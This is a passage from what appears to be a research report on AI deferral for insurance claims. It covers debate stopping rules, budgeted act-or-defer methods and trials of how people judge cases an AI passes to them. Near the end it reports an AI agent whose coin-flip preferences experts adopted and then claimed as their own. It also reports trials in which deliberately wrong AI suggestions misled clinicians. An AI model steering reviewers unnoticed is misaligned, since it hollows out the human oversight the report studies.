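Whether the insurer should defer on first-round disagreement instead depends on the cost of a review. Doing so adds 1,825 reviews and removes 469 AI errors. With a perfect reviewer, it pays if an error costs more than 1,825/469, or about 3.9 reviews. A fallible reviewer with an error rate of *h* on the added questions makes 1,825*h* new mistakes, so the break-even cost of an error, measured in reviews, is

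1,825 / (469 − 1,825*h*)

| Reviewer's error rate on the added questions | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9 reviews |
| 10% | 6.4 reviews |
| 20% | 17.5 reviews |
| 25.7% or more | never worth it |

The deferral formula applies here with *p* equal to 469/1,825, or 25.7%. If a review costs $100 and the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is worthwhile only when a wrong decision costs more than about $1,750. A reviewer who is wrong 25.7% of the time or more is never worth using, which is a fairly strict limit for questions on which three models disagreed.

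Further reviews bring smaller gains. Moving from the fixed cut-off to the shortlist rule adds about 190 reviews and removes about 15 errors. With a perfect reviewer, the change is worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth more than about 13 reviews. It is never worthwhile if the reviewer is wrong on more than about 8% of the added questions.

Deferring on first-round disagreement needs only three model calls per question, while a four-round debate needs twelve. But the fixed cut-off leaves about the same number of errors with 440 fewer reviews, so the nine extra calls per question are worthwhile if they cost less than the reviews they save. At $100 a review, they almost certainly would.

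### Whether to run another round

Letting the agents continue is a third choice, and another round is worth running only if it could change what the insurer does. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of being wrong and the reviewer has a 10% chance, an error costs $2,000, and a review costs $100. The expected cost is $400 if the insurer acts on the AI's answer and $300 if it defers to the reviewer. A further round costs $1 and is equally likely to lower the AI's chance of error to 5% or raise it to 35%. The insurer would act in the first case, at an expected cost of $100, and defer in the second, at $300. Including the $1 for the round, the expected cost falls from $300 to $201.

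If the round makes the agents agree without separating right answers from wrong ones, the chance of error stays at 20% and the insurer has wasted $1. If the insurer then mistakes the agreement for evidence and acts, it pays an expected $400 instead of $300.

Hu and colleagues stop debates when the results stop changing. In their experiments, seven copies of a model judge a whole set of questions. After each round, a program counts how many copies are right on each question and fits a smooth distribution to these counts. It compares the cumulative distribution with the one from the previous round, and stops the debates once the largest gap between the two has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. The debates stopped after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and the questions. Accuracy was at most 1.03 percentage points lower than after the full ten rounds.

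The method saves computing power, but it cannot select claims for review because it gives one stopping point for a whole set of questions. It also requires the right answers, since it counts how many copies are correct. The insurer could use it on old claims to choose a limit on rounds. A stable result may also be wrong. On JudgeBench, a test of how well models compare two answers, most groups were unanimous by the third round, with either all seven copies right or all seven wrong.

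*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* sets the number of debate rounds separately for each question. After each round, a model scores how closely the agents agree, from 0 to 1. A statistical test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s combines the evidence from these scores. The debate ends when there is enough evidence that it has converged usefully or that it has not, or after eight rounds if neither threshold is reached. The agents were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

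| | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rounds under the test | 1.01 | 7.99 |
| Accuracy under the test | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy after five rounds | 99.0% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy of a first-round vote | 99.0% | 94.4% |

On MMLU, the test reached the eight-round limit for 99.5% of questions. The agents did agree, but in the calibration debates their average agreement score was slightly higher for wrong answers (0.95) than for right ones (0.93), so the scores could never justify stopping. An insurer that treated reaching the limit as a sign of doubt would have sent nearly every question to a person, although the agents were right on 94% of them.

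The calibration used only 40 questions per subject. At these accuracy levels, 40 questions yield two or three wrong answers on MMLU and probably at most one on GSM8K. To trust such a test, the insurer would need many more old claims that the agents got wrong.

The effect of some stopping rules depends heavily on the number of agents and options. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) includes a rule that stops the debate as soon as one option has a majority. When an odd number of agents choose between "pay" and "refuse", one option always has a majority in the first round, so no debate takes place. The paper's alternative stops the debate once the entropy of the votes is low enough, which requires unanimity when there are three agents and four options.

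A good stopping rule also needs a good way to choose the answer afterwards. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide when to stop a debate and to choose the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B debaters on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the trained moderator reached 72.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 66.2% when it only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and 62.0% when it only chose the answer after a fixed three rounds. But on one set of competition mathematics problems, learned stopping followed by an ordinary model judge did as well as the trained moderator.

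### When more rounds create wrong agreement

*Completing Missing Annotation* provides the clearest test of deferring to a person when models keep disagreeing. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B decide whether a passage supports an answer to a search query. One starts from the position that it does, and the other that it doesn't. If they agree within two rounds, the program accepts their label. Otherwise, a person decides.

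The agents failed to agree on only 3.5% of the 700 passages that experts had also labelled. Their agreed labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for relevant and irrelevant passages) of 95.2%. A competing method deferred cases when a single model's adjusted confidence was low. Its accuracy was 82.1% when it also deferred 3.5% of cases, and it had to defer half of them to reach 96.3%.

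This result for final disagreement is much better than the MMLU-Pro counts suggest. The task is easier in some ways, since there are only two possible labels and the evidence is provided. The opposed starting positions may also help, because at least one agent has to abandon its assigned position before the two can agree. In an ordinary debate, the agents may share a mistake from the start.

In labelling 116,622 passages, the agents still disagreed on about 12,200 after one round and on 4,056 after two, so the second round reduced the number of passages needing review by two thirds. In the smaller test set, where a model settled the remaining disagreements, allowing a second round raised accuracy from 90.0% to 93.3%, and allowing a third left it almost unchanged at 93.2%.

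Continuing beyond that could do harm. In the 651 debates that the researchers continued after agreement in round one, the share of agreed labels that were wrong fell from 5.0% to 3.9% after round two, then rose to 5.1% by round five. The paper attributes the rise to passages that were still ambiguous after two rounds, which the agents then wrongly agreed to call irrelevant. The rise is only about seven cases, so its size is uncertain, but in those cases a label that had been right or in dispute became an error that nobody would review.

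A debate cost about $0.0005 and a human label $0.10, so the researchers could have afforded many more rounds before stopping. Adding agents did not help. With four copies instead of two, the share of deferred cases rose from 3.5% to 11.2%, and balanced accuracy on the rest fell from 95.2% to 94.3%.

### A budget for wrong actions

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, combine the choices to act, continue and defer in one rule. The user first sets a budget β, the largest acceptable share of all cases in which the system acts and is wrong. After each round, a program does the following:

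1. It reduces the debate to two numbers, the averaged probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up.
2. It finds the old debates with the most similar numbers at the same round and calculates how often their leading answers were right.
3. It subtracts one safety margin because the old debates are not exactly like the new one, and another because they are a limited sample.
4. If the result is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise it runs another round, and after the fourth it defers.

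The required level is 1 − α, where α is β minus one deduction for the chance that the calibration is misleading (0.03 in the experiments) and another for information lost by reducing the debate to two numbers (0.02). Unlike the coverage guarantee, this guarantee allows the system to stop at any round. But it depends on two assumptions that Wang and colleagues can test but not prove: that the margin for dissimilar debates is wide enough, and that the two numbers lose no more information than the 0.02 allows.

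The safety margins require a lot of data. The program considers the nearest 128, 256 or 512 old debates. With *k* of them, the margin for sampling is

√(ln 400 / 2*k*)

where 400 comes from four rounds, three neighbourhood sizes and the deduction of 0.03. For 512 debates, the margin is 0.077. Even if all 512 leading answers were right, the program could certify an accuracy of only 92.3%. Once the deductions are included, the system can never act if the budget is below about 12.7%. An insurer that would accept wrong automatic decisions on 5% of claims would have to change the settings. With deductions of 0.01 each, it would still need about 3,900 closely similar old debates, with the right answer leading in every one.

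The experiments used much larger budgets, from 22% to 77%. In all six sets of questions, the budget exceeded the error rate from simply answering everything after the last round. The guarantee therefore allowed more wrong actions than a system that never deferred would have made. The results were far better than the guarantee required:

| Questions | Error rate if all answered | Share answered | Accuracy on those |
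|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 8% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 5% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, academic subjects | 16% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 28% | 53.3% | 82.5% |
| LogiQA, logic | 24% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| MuSR, reasoning about stories | 34% | 9.0% | 70.3% |

On the four sets where Wang and colleagues consider the method usable, which exclude GPQA and MuSR, wrong actions used 9% to 12% of the budget. This low share is less impressive because they had chosen each budget to keep it at or below 10% on training data.

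A plain confidence threshold did about as well here too. When the researchers tuned one to answer the same share of MMLU-Pro questions (71.1%), its accuracy was 93.8%, against 93.9% for their method. Across the four usable sets, neither a confidence threshold nor a trained classifier differed from their method by more than 1.6 points. Wang and colleagues offer a way to turn a stated tolerance for error into a rule before the system goes into use, and do not claim that it selects better cases.

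Checking after every round let the system stop after an average of 2.2 rounds on MMLU-Pro, instead of four. A version that always ran all four rounds answered slightly fewer questions (69.1%), with 94.4% accuracy. For an insurer, this suggests stopping early on claims where one answer has a large lead and high confidence, and running the extra rounds on the rest.

### Fetching the missing fact

A reviewer helps only by having information that the models lack or by reasoning better from the same file. When the file lacks the decisive fact, getting it may be cheaper than deferring. If getting it costs *e* and leaves the AI with an error rate of *p′*, the expected cost is *e* + *p′L*. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of being wrong about when a pipe began to leak, and an adjuster with the same file has a 20% chance. With the earlier costs, the expected cost is $600 for acting and $500 for deferring.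 If a plumber's report costs $150 and reduces the AI's chance of error to 4%, the expected cost of getting the report and then acting is $230.

In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025), two agents debate while a moderator tracks how far their probabilities differ, whether they cite the same evidence, and how good their evidence and arguments are. The debate stops when the evidence is good enough and further rounds no longer reduce the disagreement or the uncertainty. If uncertainty remains, the system writes a plan for what to retrieve next.

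Their main test used 1,500 medical cases that listed current symptoms but no laboratory results or patient history. When the models chose from a list of 30 diseases, accuracy was 95–97%. When they could name any disease, it fell to 73–78%, partly because many of the cases did not contain enough information for a diagnosis. A doctor given the same symptoms would also lack the laboratory results, so ordering a test could help more than asking for a second opinion. Pitre and colleagues likewise found that retrieved source material improved their debates far more than extra agents did.

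Sometimes the person who asked the question has the missing fact. In Davila and colleagues' robot experiments, a debate could therefore end in a question to the user. A shortlist of the remaining answers can help the insurer choose what to ask. If the shortlist is "pay in full" and "pay for repairs only", the insurer could ask the customer whether the floor was already damaged before the leak. The question is worth asking only if at least one plausible reply would change the payment.

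## How people do with the cases passed to them

Deferring to people helps only if they judge the deferred claims better than the AI does, and claims that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people.

### Accuracy on deferred cases

Few trials have measured how well people judge deferred cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that most evaluations of deferral are simulations. Researchers collect answers from people and from a model separately, then calculate how a team would have scored if people had answered the deferred cases. This assumes that people judge a case the same way when they know the AI has deferred as they would if there were no AI.

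Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested that assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI decided whether each photograph contained an animal, and deferred on the 1% or so for which its score fell in an unreliable range. Each of 198 people judged 80 deferred images, 20 under each of four messages:

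| Message with the image | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the published averages. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were right about 96% of the time. They were a different group, but the harder images probably explain most of the gap.

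People also tended to fail on the same images as the AI. They were right on 66.3% of the images that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 images so that the AI was wrong on half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the deferred images. Adjusted for this difference, people's accuracy is about 60% with no message and 63% when they are told of the deferral. At those rates, asking people would be justified only if preventing one error were worth about 50 reviews with no message, or about 20 when people know that the AI deferred.

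Jabbour and colleagues tested 259 clinicians on patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. The clinicians first judged three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced predictions that were likely to mislead. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI deferred or would have deferred:

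| | No AI | Saw the prediction | Told the AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Only about 11% of the AI's hidden predictions were right, so the clinicians did far better than the AI would have. But the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to rely on something like low confidence or disagreement, and would defer on many cases it had right.

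The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean the condition was absent, or given more weight to the predictions they could still see. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the trial was too small to compare these groups reliably. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

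Knowing about the deferral helped in the first trial and may have hurt in the second. One difference is that Bondi and colleagues' AI deferred on the whole image, while the clinicians in the second trial still had predictions for the patient's other conditions. If the insurer's AI approves payment for a kitchen floor and defers on the ceiling, the adjuster may be too quick to leave the ceiling out of the payment. The insurer could have the AI defer the whole claim or require a separate decision on each item.

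Both trials used a single AI, so neither shows how people do on cases that several models have debated without agreeing.

### Wrong suggestions

An adjuster who sees the AI's preferred answer with the claim may do worse than one who sees only the claim. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half the physicians, three of the AI's six suggestions contained deliberate errors.

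In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited results from a muscle test that the physicians had never been given. Physicians who received some flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received accurate ones. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores by about 23 points on each. Since every physician took the course, we can't tell from the trial how much the course helped.

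*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports an earlier trial with 457 clinicians. Their diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a deliberately biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not undo the harm.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

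The reviewer's confidence is no safeguard either. According to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026), Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films. With wrong AI advice, people gave a third as many correct answers but were more than twice as confident.

An AI's preferred answer is wrong more often than usual on the cases it defers. In Bondi and colleagues' trial, seeing the prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points when the AI was right. At those rates, showing the prediction would help only if the AI were right on more than 63% of deferred images, but it was right on 57.7%. A shortlist of possible answers might do less harm because it need not show which one the AI prefers, but none of these trials tested one.

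People can also gain little from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so physicians with access to it gained only about an eighth of what they would have gained by matching its score.

### When AI advisers disagree

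An adjuster may disagree with the AI, or may have to choose between AI advisers that disagree. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an experiment with 440 people. People became less confident when the AI's advice conflicted with their own judgment, and confidence fell more among those who rejected the advice. An adjuster who correctly overrules the AI may therefore feel less sure than one who wrongly gives in.

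In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people received a second opinion on an AI's recommendation. How much they relied on the AI depended on whether the second opinion agreed with it, but not on whether the opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 participants one, three or five AI advisers. The participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice. They made better decisions with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks, and five gave no further benefit.

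This table shows how often people who disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel switched to its answer:

| Panel's vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People were sensibly more cautious when the panel was closely divided. After a 4–1 vote, their decisions were more accurate than their initial answers on all three tasks. After a 3–2 vote, accuracy did not change significantly on any task, even with an explanation from every adviser, and confidence fell on two. These close votes are the cases an insurer would be most likely to pass to a person.

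Agreement can also mislead a reviewer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars. An AI assessed each car once from photographs and once from its specifications, then gave combined advice. The researchers chose the cars so that this advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, which made agreement uninformative.

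| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Assessments agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Assessments disagreed, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

When people could see whether the models agreed, they treated agreement as evidence but did not respond to disagreement. So an adjuster who spot-checks settled claims should probably decide before seeing that the models were unanimous.

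In all four rows, people were right on about 62% to 66% of the cars, but accepting the advice every time would have made them right on 75%. Human review made these decisions worse, including when the assessments disagreed.

Customers may also react to disagreement. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) reports on a study in which 135 adults consulted a chatbot that played a doctor and asked an AI for a second opinion. When the AI disagreed, participants saw the medical assessment as less certain and the doctor as lazier.

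### What to give the reviewer

The evidence favours starting with just the case file and a note that the AI deferred. What to add next is less clear, because none of the trials here compared every form of handover on the same cases.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors and online participants relied more on wrong AI suggestions when the suggestions came with written reasoning. Highlighting parts of the text did not have this effect. For a water claim, the AI could highlight the plumber's date without recommending a decision. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, however, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% without significantly reducing rejection of wrong advice.

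An adjuster who sees arguments should see one for each side. Human judges in the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues improved after reading both sides but not after consulting a one-sided adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, an adviser who shared the judge's initial belief raised accuracy only from 60.0% to 61.3%. The instructions in *Confirmation bias* include a useful warning that both arguments may be flawed, so a mistake in the case for "pay" does not prove that "refuse" is right. The researchers chose the questions in these experiments, so the results may not carry over to cases that an AI defers.

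Having the adjuster judge the claim before seeing any advice may not improve accuracy. Bihorac cites a recommendation that physicians work this way, but the trials she describes do not show a clear benefit. In one, 70 physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with help from an increasingly unreliable AI, and recording their own judgment first did not improve their accuracy.

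The first of these trials also showed that the AI can agree with a physician because it has seen the physician's answer. When the AI had seen a physician's list of three diagnoses, its own answer included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. Bihorac suggests that the physician and the AI each record an impression before seeing the other's. Doing the same with deferred claims would also let the insurer measure how accurate its adjusters are without help.

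### Workload

Deferral can save a great deal of time. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would have to review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which would take 3 hours instead of 302. They calculated the 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every image, but they also estimate that easy images take about one second, which would reduce the full job to about 33 hours.

Neither Bondi and colleagues nor Jabbour and colleagues varied the number of deferred cases, so their trials do not show how accuracy changes with how often cases are deferred. Every image in the Serengeti trial was a deferred case, while in practice a reviewer might see hard cases only occasionally. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to make the system credible, which suggests one risk of rare errors. An adjuster who has watched the AI get a hundred claims right may be less alert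 to the next mistake.

A system that defers most cases can leave people too little time to review each one. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and has one adjuster working eight hours. If the system defers 3.5% of claims, as in the passage-labelling experiment, the adjuster has almost 14 minutes for each. If it defers 94%, as the shortlist rule did for law questions, the adjuster has about 30 seconds. That may be only enough time to accept whatever answer is on the screen. The experiments on wrong suggestions would then be more relevant than those on deferral. The insurer could measure the effect of workload by adding old claims with known outcomes to the queue on both quiet and busy days.

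### Who answers for the decision

Some people would want a person to decide even if the AI were more accurate. One of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, asked about predicting whether defendants would reoffend, wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility." Others seem to have felt similarly. When asked whether the AI was responsible for the outcome, participants gave average ratings of 1.0 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 6.

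An adjuster can explain the decision to the customer, and a manager can overrule it or hold the adjuster to account. This reason for deferring to people is strongest when the only dispute is how lenient to be, since there may then be no correct answer for judging whether the adjuster or the AI is more accurate.

When a case has a right answer, leaving people responsible for the decision can lead to worse results. Jabbour and colleagues quote a description of deferral as a "first-class safety mechanism" that lets clinicians keep their autonomy. They object that deferral is not neutral, because in their trial it led clinicians to leave more patients untreated.

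Responsibility also means little if the person only approves the AI's choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. The experts did not know that a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour on four analytical decisions and the final recommendation.

The experts chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Accuracy did not suffer because neither option was wrong, but the coin flips had determined most of the choices the experts took responsibility for.

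AI advice does not always have this much influence. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants found the AI more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. That comparison could miss an effect if advice made some people give more and others less. The experts also worked through their analysis with the agent, which may have given it more chances to influence them than a conversation would.

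An insurer could check whether its reviews have become a formality by repeating the coin-flip test on old claims about leniency. If adjusters usually choose whichever answer the AI recommends, they should decide such claims before they see it.
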